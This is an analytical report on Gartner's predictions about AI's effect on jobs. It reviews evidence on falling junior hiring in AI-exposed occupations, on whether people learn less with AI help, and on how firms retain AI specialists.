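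Slow adoption would delay job creation along with job losses, so it doesn't by itself make an early or a late crossover more likely. Whether the losses or the gains come first matters more. Companies can cancel a vacancy as soon as they expect AI to do the work, but the new products and lower prices that would create jobs come only after AI is working well, so the losses would come first, as Goldman expects.

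Recessions could also concentrate the job losses. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Lichtenberg reported that in 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment. A company that could already manage with fewer clerks may wait until sales fall to cut their jobs.

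Forecasters see little sign of such a downturn yet. In mid-2026 Indeed Hiring Lab's panel of economists expected American unemployment to stay at about 4.4 per cent until mid-2027. In November Goldman forecast one more year of little hiring and few layoffs, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That forecast ends in late 2027, just before 2028, when Gartner expects AI to start creating more jobs than it eliminates. If a recession began in 2028, employers could make several years' worth of AI-related cuts at once, and the crossover would probably come later.

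## Is AI removing the jobs in which people learn?

Even if AI creates more jobs than it eliminates from 2028, employers may not find enough people who can do them. Gartner's HR practice argues that AI is taking over the work in which junior staff prepare for senior posts. Several large studies show that American employers have hired fewer young people into work exposed to AI since late 2022, though economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused. In experiments, people often learn less when AI gives them the answers. Gartner expects a shortage of experienced staff to follow, but nobody has observed one yet.

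### How a net gain can leave jobs unfilled

According to Gartner, fewer people get a first job in their field, and those who are hired get less practice. AI also helps these juniors meet their targets, so managers may not notice the gap in their skills until the firm grows and too few of them are ready for senior posts.

This can happen while the number of jobs rises, as in a hypothetical accounting firm with 100 juniors and 100 seniors. Juniors need five years to qualify for senior work, so each year the firm hires 20 juniors and promotes 20 to replace the seniors who leave. It then adopts AI and halves its junior hiring. After five years it has 50 juniors, but cheaper audits have brought in so much business that it needs 160 seniors. AI has eliminated 50 jobs and created 60, a net gain of ten. But promotions have only matched departures, so the 60 new posts are empty, and from now on the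 firm will promote ten people a year while 20 leave.

The firm could recruit from competitors, but not if they have all done the same. The 60 posts add nothing to employment while they are empty, so a severe shortage would also undermine Gartner's jobs forecast. On this timetable, the juniors employers didn't hire in 2023 would be missing from senior posts in 2028, when Gartner expects AI to start creating more jobs than it eliminates.

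### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

The most closely watched evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment after November 2022 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. By the same calculation, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

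Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent, not by a fifth, because they found more work in occupations less exposed to AI. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

Employers are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, but those who already have jobs are not leaving or losing them more often than before. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to augment their work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, AI is weakest at what juniors are supposed to learn on the job, which would make Gartner's worry more serious.

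ADP's clients are not typical of American employers, however. In the payroll sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap was 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. So the finding is fairly solid for office work in business, but the 19 per cent figure is a poor guide to the whole economy.

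In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations. Their May 2026 revision uses the online résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 firms had by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. Junior employment then fell at adopters, by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. The main cause was again slower hiring.

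Hosseini and Lichtinger analysed job advertisements and found that, after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior staff at firms that had adopted AI. They found no measurable shift of senior tasks into junior jobs. Such a shift could have offset the loss of routine practice by giving juniors harder work sooner.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within states and found a similar decline in official records. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is a share of a smaller workforce. An employer that used to hire 30 people a year for a young workforce of 100 has the same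 hiring rate if it now hires 24 for a workforce of 80.

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which examined unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when most new graduates look for work. Their unemployment rate was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

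This is good evidence against a sudden crisis in 2026, but it is compatible with a slow loss of entry-level jobs. If hiring has been weak since 2023, most of the summers in the comparison were already affected. A graduate who takes a shop job instead of becoming a financial analyst also isn't unemployed, but she misses the practice Gartner is worried about.

### How much of the decline has AI caused?

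Google's economists made the best-known case against blaming AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, pointed out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. The US Federal Reserve had just begun its steepest series of interest-rate rises in four decades, and many exposed jobs are in industries such as finance and information that they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. They also thought the decline came too quickly. In software engineering and customer service, almost half of it had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large companies. (Google sells AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion.)

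Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that hiring may have fallen so quickly because employers expected AI to do the work soon, not because it already could. A recruit takes years to repay the cost of training, so cutting hiring on that expectation would have made sense even in early 2023. If employers expected too much of AI, the decline could be temporary. The explanation also doesn't account for job advertisements that disappeared before ChatGPT existed.

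Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but are not a good explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. In the August revision of their payroll study, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 percentage points after they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. Tucker offers a better estimate, that monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, which would leave about nine of the 12 percentage points unexplained by rates.

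Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that a general hiring freeze can seem to affect only young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. The contrast between age groups can therefore be misleading. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start at a wider range of ages.

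Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic explains less than one might expect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that employment in the industry grew sharply in the early 2020s and has since weakened, but only about one young graduate in ten works there. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, their estimate for young workers barely changed, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller.

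The pandemic distorted the starting point because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020. Measured from 2018–2019, young people's employment in these occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

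The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. In a second version of the sample, the gap drops from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Perhaps employers are avoiding recent graduates because the pandemic left them less well prepared. But if AI is best at what universities teach, allowing for education also removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

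Remote work is the other serious possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Jobs that people can do from home are often also exposed to AI, and employers may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to teach them. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to measure.

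Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same approach to their payroll records and still found an effect of AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and advertisements, while payrolls record whom firms actually employ. But Lambert and Schindler's data cover four countries and a much wider range of employers. Fairlie and Wu, using a third source, also found some evidence linking graduate unemployment in 2026 to remote work.

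AI has probably caused part of the decline, though how much is unknown. Jobs have disappeared fastest where people use AI to automate tasks, a pattern that remote work and interest rates alone wouldn't explain. Fortune (2026) quoted Brynjolfsson as saying in June, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." A graduate whom a bank turns away misses the same amount of practice whether the reason is AI or interest rates, so the supply of experienced staff depends more on how long the decline lasts than on its cause.

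### Do people learn less when AI helps them?

Gartner also claims that the juniors who do get hired learn less. In the experiment closest to this claim, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

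The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, and it was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI probably learned more because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Using AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

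Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts.

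The experiment is a loose test of Gartner's claim because most of the programmers had at least seven years' experience. It also measured learning over only about an hour, and the AI it tested was a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more, because they leave people less to think about. The finding goes against the commercial interest of Tamkin's employer, Anthropic, which sells coding assistants.

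*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments on other kinds of learning, and their results vary widely. The table shows how people performed later, without AI's help. "SD" means standard deviations.

| Participants | Help from AI | Later result, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 secondary-school students learning maths | Tutor that could give answers | Exam scores 17% lower |
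| Another group in the same trial | Tutor that gave hints | No detectable loss |
| 1,222 people in several trials | Assistant | About 0.42 SD lower, mainly among people who asked for solutions |
| 120 people | Unrestricted chatbot for studying | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| 117 people writing essays | ChatGPT | No detectable difference in knowledge |
| 211 people | Assistant | 0.27 SD higher, with most of the gain lasting a week |

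The maths trial is the most informative because it randomly assigned students to a tutor that could give answers or one that gave hints. Both tutors used the same AI model. The tutor that could give answers raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and a teacher who saw only those scores would have thought it a success. This is very close to Gartner's point that people can meet their targets without gaining depth. But the tutor that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent without the later loss, so AI doesn't have to make people learn less. Fan cautions that these experiments are too small and too specific to show whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

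Other research seems to point the opposite way, because AI often helps beginners most. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) found that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task 55.8 per cent faster, and suggested that such tools might help people move into programming careers. Shen and Tamkin note that studies of call centres, consulting and legal work have also found the largest gains among less experienced or less skilled workers.

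These studies measured what people produce with AI, not what they can do without it. A beginner's work can improve a lot with AI even if they learn little. One study that Shen and Tamkin cite compared AI to an exoskeleton, because consultants who had used it for technical work lost their new abilities when they no longer had it. Large gains also don't guarantee beginners more jobs, unless firms have more work for them or let them take over some of what senior staff do.

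Senior staff still need skill without AI because they have to notice when AI is wrong, and the programmers with AI fell furthest behind the others at finding errors. For routine tasks, it is reasonable to argue that this skill no longer matters, since people will always have AI at work. AI may eventually become reliable enough that nobody needs to check it. The shortage of experienced people that Gartner describes would then be much less of a problem, but many of the senior jobs Gartner expects AI to create might not be needed either.

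There is hardly any evidence yet on whether people who learned their jobs with AI are less ready for promotion. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that promotion rates rose very slightly at firms adopting AI, which gives no sign that managers consider their juniors unprepared. But a firm's promotion rate also rises if it promotes the same number of people each year while employing fewer juniors. People who started work after ChatGPT appeared have also had only about four years to reach a senior post.

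### Would Gartner's remedies help?

Gartner recommends simulations and guided practice, and the experiments broadly support this. In a trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Busy employees, by contrast, tend to have AI do the work for them.

The kind of guidance matters. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those whose AI feedback told them what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work, compared with those whose feedback only asked them to reflect. Feedback that did both worked best. Employers would also have to keep people from using AI when they are meant to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants assigned to do so used AI anyway.

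A larger problem is that training doesn't help people the firm never hired. The studies of young workers show that the main change is in hiring, yet Gartner's May release is about developing and promoting existing staff and doesn't advise CHROs to hire more juniors. The accounting firm in the example could train its 50 juniors well and still have too few. If remote work is part of the cause, firms could also organise office days around training and mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests.

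Gartner's other remedy is to promote people for their skills and promise instead of their past roles. Kaelyn Lowmaster of Gartner thinks AI has made success in one job a poor guide to who is ready for the next. There is good evidence that it was already a poor guide in sales before AI. In 2019 the economists Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue showed that firms tend to promote their best salespeople, who on average become worse managers than promoted colleagues who had sold less.

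Judging people on potential has its own risks. In later research at a large retail chain, the same three economists found that managers gave women higher ratings than men for performance but lower ratings for potential. The lower potential ratings accounted for much of the gap in promotions, yet women later outperformed men with the same potential ratings. Giving more weight to potential could therefore make a firm's promotions less accurate, depending on how the firm measures it.

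Announcing a skills-based policy may also change little. Researchers at Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute studied American employers that had dropped degree requirements from job advertisements, and estimated in 2024 that the change had affected fewer than one in 700 hires the year before. Nearly half of the firms had changed their advertisements but not whom they hired. Promotion may be easier to change than recruitment, because a firm already knows its own staff. To find out who is ready for a senior job, a firm would probably do better to have candidates try some of the work, including some tasks without AI, than to ask their managers who seems promising.

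## Will firms without an AI people strategy lose their best AI staff?

Many firms without an AI people strategy will lose AI staff they wanted to keep, but Gartner has not shown that having one would prevent this. The survey behind its prediction of 13 May 2026 covers how people use AI at work, and the published results include no resignation rates. Other evidence suggests that AI specialists change jobs mainly for pay, computing power and the chance to do the work they want. Gartner's advice in the same release barely covers these.

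### What does the prediction mean?

Gartner predicted that by 2027, half of the enterprises without a comprehensive AI people strategy will lose their top AI talent to rivals that "prioritize workforce enablement over basic adoption". Enablement means giving staff training and clear guidance on using AI well, instead of only giving them the software.

In Gartner's forecast, the half refers to firms, but Human Resources Director's *Employers warned* reported that companies without an AI people strategy "will lose half their top AI talent". If ten of these companies had four top AI people each, Gartner's version would mean that five companies lose their top people and the other five keep theirs, while the trade journal's version would mean that every company loses two.

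Other reports got different details wrong. CFO Dive wrote that Gartner's survey "found" that half of these firms may be at risk, but a survey of employees can't establish what will happen in 2027. ITPro's *Upskill your staff in AI or expect them to quit, says Gartner* moved the deadline up to "as soon as this year". Workplace Insight's *Firms are ignoring the needs of people in the adoption of AI* (2026) confused the prediction with Gartner's separate survey of 350 executives about layoffs and returns.

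Gartner's release doesn't define "top AI talent", and existing definitions of AI talent vary widely. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) searched American job titles and descriptions for AI keywords and classed about 0.2 per cent of people as AI talent. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) found that 7.2 per cent of workers have at least one AI skill. A typical firm with 10,000 employees would have about 20 AI staff under the first definition and 720 under the second, and neither definition identifies the best of them.

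"Lose" is just as vague, since it could mean losing some or all of these staff. For a firm with five top AI people, the table shows how likely each outcome is by the deadline, assuming that each person decides independently whether to leave.

| Each person's chance of leaving | At least one leaves | At least three leave | All five leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 36% | 89% | 25% | 0.6% |
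| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |

The first two rows use real departure rates. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 20 per cent of people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 had left within two years, compared with 36 per cent at Meta. At either rate, well over half of firms would lose at least one of their five best people. If losing one person counts, the prediction could come true even if AI people strategies make no difference.

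If it means losing the whole group, half is far too high. People sometimes leave together, which makes losing all five more likely than the table suggests, but even if they always did, the chance would be only 20 per cent at Anthropic's rate and 36 per cent at Meta's.

Gartner does not say what makes a strategy comprehensive, so if a firm with a strategy loses its best people, Gartner could say the strategy was incomplete. The deadline is also unclear, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

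### What did Gartner's surveys measure?

In the first quarter of 2026, Gartner asked 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries about AI at work as part of its Global Labor Market Survey. Nineteen per cent said AI saved them no time. Of the employees whose company provided AI tools, 88 per cent also used personal AI tools for work. Managers and executives made up 73 per cent of the highly productive users.

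These figures are self-reports from a single point in time. To connect them with resignations, Gartner would need to follow the same people to see who left, and compare firms that have a people strategy with firms that don't. If half of the firms in each group lose their top AI staff, having a strategy makes no difference.

The release comes closest to making a link in a remark by Diana Sanchez, a Gartner analyst, that using personal tools "drives attrition risks with critical talent". She may think that people with poor company tools will look for an employer with better ones. Employees who used both kinds of tool were indeed 1.7 times more likely to report saving significant time than those who used only the company's. But 88 per cent of employees use personal tools, so the habit can't do much to predict which of them will leave, and staff at rival firms presumably use them too. Employees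 who can make up for poor company tools with good personal ones may even have one less reason to leave.

Estimates of how many employees bring their own AI tools to work also vary. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 15,000 employees in 29 countries and found that between 23 and 58 per cent did so, depending on the industry. The two surveys may have used different questions, and Gartner's percentage covers only people who already had company tools.

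The 73 per cent is hard to interpret because Gartner didn't publish the share of managers among the AI users it surveyed. Managers would be hardly more productive than other users if they made up 70 per cent of the group, but far more productive if they made up 20 per cent. If "top AI talent" means the most productive users, most of the people Gartner expects firms to lose are managers and executives rather than engineers.

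In December 2025, 27 per cent of 197 senior leaders told Gartner that they had a comprehensive AI strategy. If the other 73 per cent represent firms without an AI people strategy, and half of those firms lose their top AI talent as predicted, then roughly 36 per cent of all firms will lose it.

The 27 per cent is only a rough stand-in because it refers to an AI strategy, although ITPro reported it as an AI people strategy. A bank can have a detailed plan for buying AI systems and almost nothing on training or careers, so the share of firms without a people strategy is probably higher than 73 per cent. The survey also counted leaders rather than firms, and the leaders judged for themselves what was comprehensive. Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

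A stricter standard would raise it further. In another Gartner survey, reported in *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift* (Torres, 2026), 4 per cent of technology leaders had plans to redesign roles for a workforce of people and AI agents. If a comprehensive people strategy must include such plans, 96 per cent of firms lack one, and the prediction implies that 48 per cent of all firms will lose their top AI staff.

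### Are skilled people ready to leave?

Gartner's other research suggests that skilled staff are unusually reluctant to move. In June, Gartner (2026) reported that 30 per cent of 3,072 employees would rather stay in their jobs, even with a better offer, because of the unstable economy. Highly skilled employees were 39 per cent more likely than less skilled ones to stay. Only 48 per cent of candidates had accepted their latest job offer, down from 85 per cent two years earlier.

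Quit rates are at their lowest in more than a decade, according to Work Institute's *Retention Report 2026*. Employees may be staying more because they lack good alternatives than because they are satisfied. McKinsey's *How AI is—and isn’t—changing the future of work* reports that the share of first-year employees who intended to quit fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2025, while their development and the quality of their managers barely improved.

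If so, resignations could rise quickly once hiring picks up. In another Gartner survey, of 11,838 employees, intent to stay had fallen by 19 per cent over two years. Gartner (2026) found that the share of employees in Australia actively looking for a new job rose from 19.4 per cent in late 2025 to 26.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, as confidence in the job market improved. A stronger job market could therefore make the prediction come true even if firms' AI strategies stayed the same.

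AI specialists may be less cautious about changing jobs than other workers, since employers are competing for them even while other hiring is weak. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI's Talent Trap* (2026) found that AI and machine-learning jobs were among the corporate roles with the highest combined rates of hiring and attrition. But rapid hiring alone can make a combined rate high, so the finding doesn't show that these specialists leave more often than other staff.

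### Why do AI specialists change jobs?

Moves by elite researchers are the best documented. Their reasons include pay, shares in companies that may soon go public, computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Some also want to earn as much as they can before AI takes over more of their work.

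Staff have left Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for reasons that more help with using AI, such as training, would not have addressed. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to current and former employees, colleagues left because of large cash offers, shares in rival companies, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. One former engineer said that people who thought they had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google".

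Nolan reports data from the firm Zeki on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio was 22 to one in 2025. These ratios measure growth as well as retention. Two laboratories that each have 1,000 staff and lose 100 are equally good at keeping people, but if one hires 200 and the other hires 1,000, their ratios are two to one and ten to one.

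SignalFire's retention rates avoid this problem, and they suggest that pay isn't the only thing that keeps staff. Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its recruits for two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to match Meta's highest salary offers, TechRepublic reports. Staff may have stayed because they believed in Anthropic's mission, but those who expected their shares to rise in value also had a financial reason to stay.

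Most enterprises employ people who put AI to use rather than people who invent it, and their priorities are more ordinary. The Emirati technology group G42 published a survey of 750 AI professionals in the United States. Seventy per cent considered job security important, 68 per cent pay and 67 per cent work-life balance, but fewer than half were satisfied with each. Researchers wanted autonomy, while implementation specialists were drawn to competitive salaries and rapid promotion. In its introduction to the report, G42's *What AI Experts Want From Their Employers*, the company says that pay matters less than cutting-edge projects, which is hard to square with those percentages. (G42 is itself recruiting AI specialists.)

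Pay and equipment can also strongly attract AI researchers. A study of 42,000 of them, summarised by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, linked their publications to US Census Bureau earnings records. Researchers who left universities for industry earned 63 per cent more than similar researchers who moved between universities. Young researchers increasingly went to large, established firms, whose computing power few universities can match. The study can't separate the effect of pay from that of computing power.

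Ordinary firms face a similar disadvantage against technology companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced job moves in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Among firms that received any AI staff, the top tenth took 73 per cent of those staff in 2022, up from 55.8 per cent in 2010. In the United States, AI staff from every sector moved to technology firms more often than other staff did. An insurer may therefore be competing with Amazon as well as other insurers to keep an AI engineer, so offering better training than other insurers do may not be enough.

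The leading firms change, however. Each year, about 27 per cent of the American firms most central to these moves dropped out of the central group, compared with just under 10 per cent for moves by other kinds of staff. Li and colleagues didn't study people strategies, so their data can't show whether a good one helps a firm move up.

### Does training make people stay or leave?

Training is central to most ideas of an AI people strategy, but it may make staff easier to poach. In EY's survey, employees who received at least 81 hours of AI training a year said they gained 14 hours of productivity a week, compared with a median of eight. They were also 55 per cent more likely to leave. In its Singapore release, EY (2025) gave 45 per cent as the worldwide figure and 55 per cent as the figure for Singapore. The discrepancy matters little, because if 29 per cent of employees normally intend to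 leave, as in the whole survey, the rate among the highly trained would be either 42 or 45 per cent.

EY's finding doesn't prove that training drives people away. EY (2026) measured willingness to quit in the next 12 months, and many people who are willing to quit never do. Only 12 per cent of employees received that much training, and they may have been specialists whom recruiters were already pursuing.

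Studies that find the opposite can be misleading too. Firms invest more in people they expect to keep, according to Indeed research reported by HR Dive. In occupations that had relied on temporary staff, training offers increased greatly once employers switched to permanent hiring. Trained employees could therefore stay longer than others even if training had no effect on how long they stayed.

*Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (Hoffman and Burks, 2017) has stronger evidence because it compares drivers at one American trucking firm under different contracts. Two of the contracts penalised drivers who quit too soon after training. Both significantly reduced quitting, so some drivers would otherwise have taken their new skills elsewhere. Such penalties might work less well for top AI staff, because a rich competitor could pay the penalty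 for them.

Training can also help a firm keep people if outsiders can't see what they have learned. *General Skills, Internal Careers* (Kamoshita, 2026) develops this theory and tests it with Japanese data. An employer sees an employee's effort to learn, but other firms don't, so the employee's best reward is promotion where they already work. This could apply to an accountant who has become good at using AI, but is less likely to apply to a researcher whose skills rivals can judge from published papers.

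Economists disagree about whether the fear of poaching leads firms to train too little. *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) found that American training grants are more common where firms face a greater risk of poaching, which suggests that the grants support training that firms would otherwise avoid. *Beyond Training* (Silliman and Willén, 2025) found that firms in competitive markets invest more in formal training, because they need skilled staff to compete.

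Refusing to train staff is unlikely to keep them either. In a survey by the recruitment company Randstad, reported by ITPro, 52 per cent of technology professionals were looking for training on their own, largely because their employers' programmes couldn't keep up. Gartner says job candidates increasingly judge employers by whether they will learn AI skills there. Training may therefore help a firm hire replacements, even if it also helps some staff leave.

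### Does job insecurity slow the use of AI?

Gartner argues that fear of losing their jobs makes employees slower to adopt AI. In its global survey, people with a positive outlook on AI were 3.4 times more likely to be highly productive. But the causation may run the other way, since people have good reason to feel positive about AI if it has made their work easier.

In a survey of 574 Australians, Gartner (2026) found that employees' confidence drove successful AI adoption more than training did. Only half reported clear guidance, training or support. In another survey, Gartner (2025) found that 37 per cent of employees could use AI but don't because their co-workers don't. Sixty-five per cent were excited about using it at work.

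Insecurity can also push people towards AI. In interviews for *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), many computer science students said they felt pressure to learn AI to find work, and one would probably not have specialised in it otherwise. The two effects are compatible, because students need to impress future employers, while employees may worry about showing their current employer how much of their work AI can do. At worst for the employer, an anxious employee might learn AI at home, say little about it at work and then use the new skills to get a job elsewhere.

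### What should a people strategy contain?

In its May release, Gartner recommended better company AI tools, training for managers, a shared collection of useful AI applications, a role for HR in decisions about AI, and frank communication about how jobs will change. It also recommended regular surveys to find out whether staff trust the company's plans.

Of these, support from managers probably has the best evidence, at least for increasing the use of AI. State of AI, a website that summarises research, reports a Gallup survey in which 79 per cent of employees used AI frequently where managers led its adoption, compared with 46 per cent elsewhere. This is only a correlation, and managers may encourage AI most in the jobs where it is most useful. There is also a reasonable case for honest communication about jobs, since so many AI professionals value job security and so few are satisfied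 with theirs. But a company can't credibly promise security while cutting staff. Executives focused on job cuts are half as likely to invest in AI training, according to research by the benefits company Businessolver in Human Resources Director's *Why AI upskilling falls short when C-suite is focused on job cuts* (2026).

The main thing missing from Gartner's May advice is what AI specialists ask for, such as better pay, enough computing power and interesting projects. In its June release, Gartner comes closer to meeting these demands by advising firms to decide which critical roles deserve extra pay and to make internal moves easier. L.E.K. Consulting adds that AI staff need a clear, ambitious plan for their work because they become frustrated when executives keep changing direction.

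Firms seem to be missing an opportunity to fill AI roles internally. Revelio Labs (2026) found that only about 18 per cent of people who moved into AI roles from another career did so within the same company, compared with 28 per cent for career changes of all kinds. The difference is partly because AI work is so technical. But a firm that trains its analysts in AI and then fills every AI post from outside gives them a good reason to apply elsewhere.
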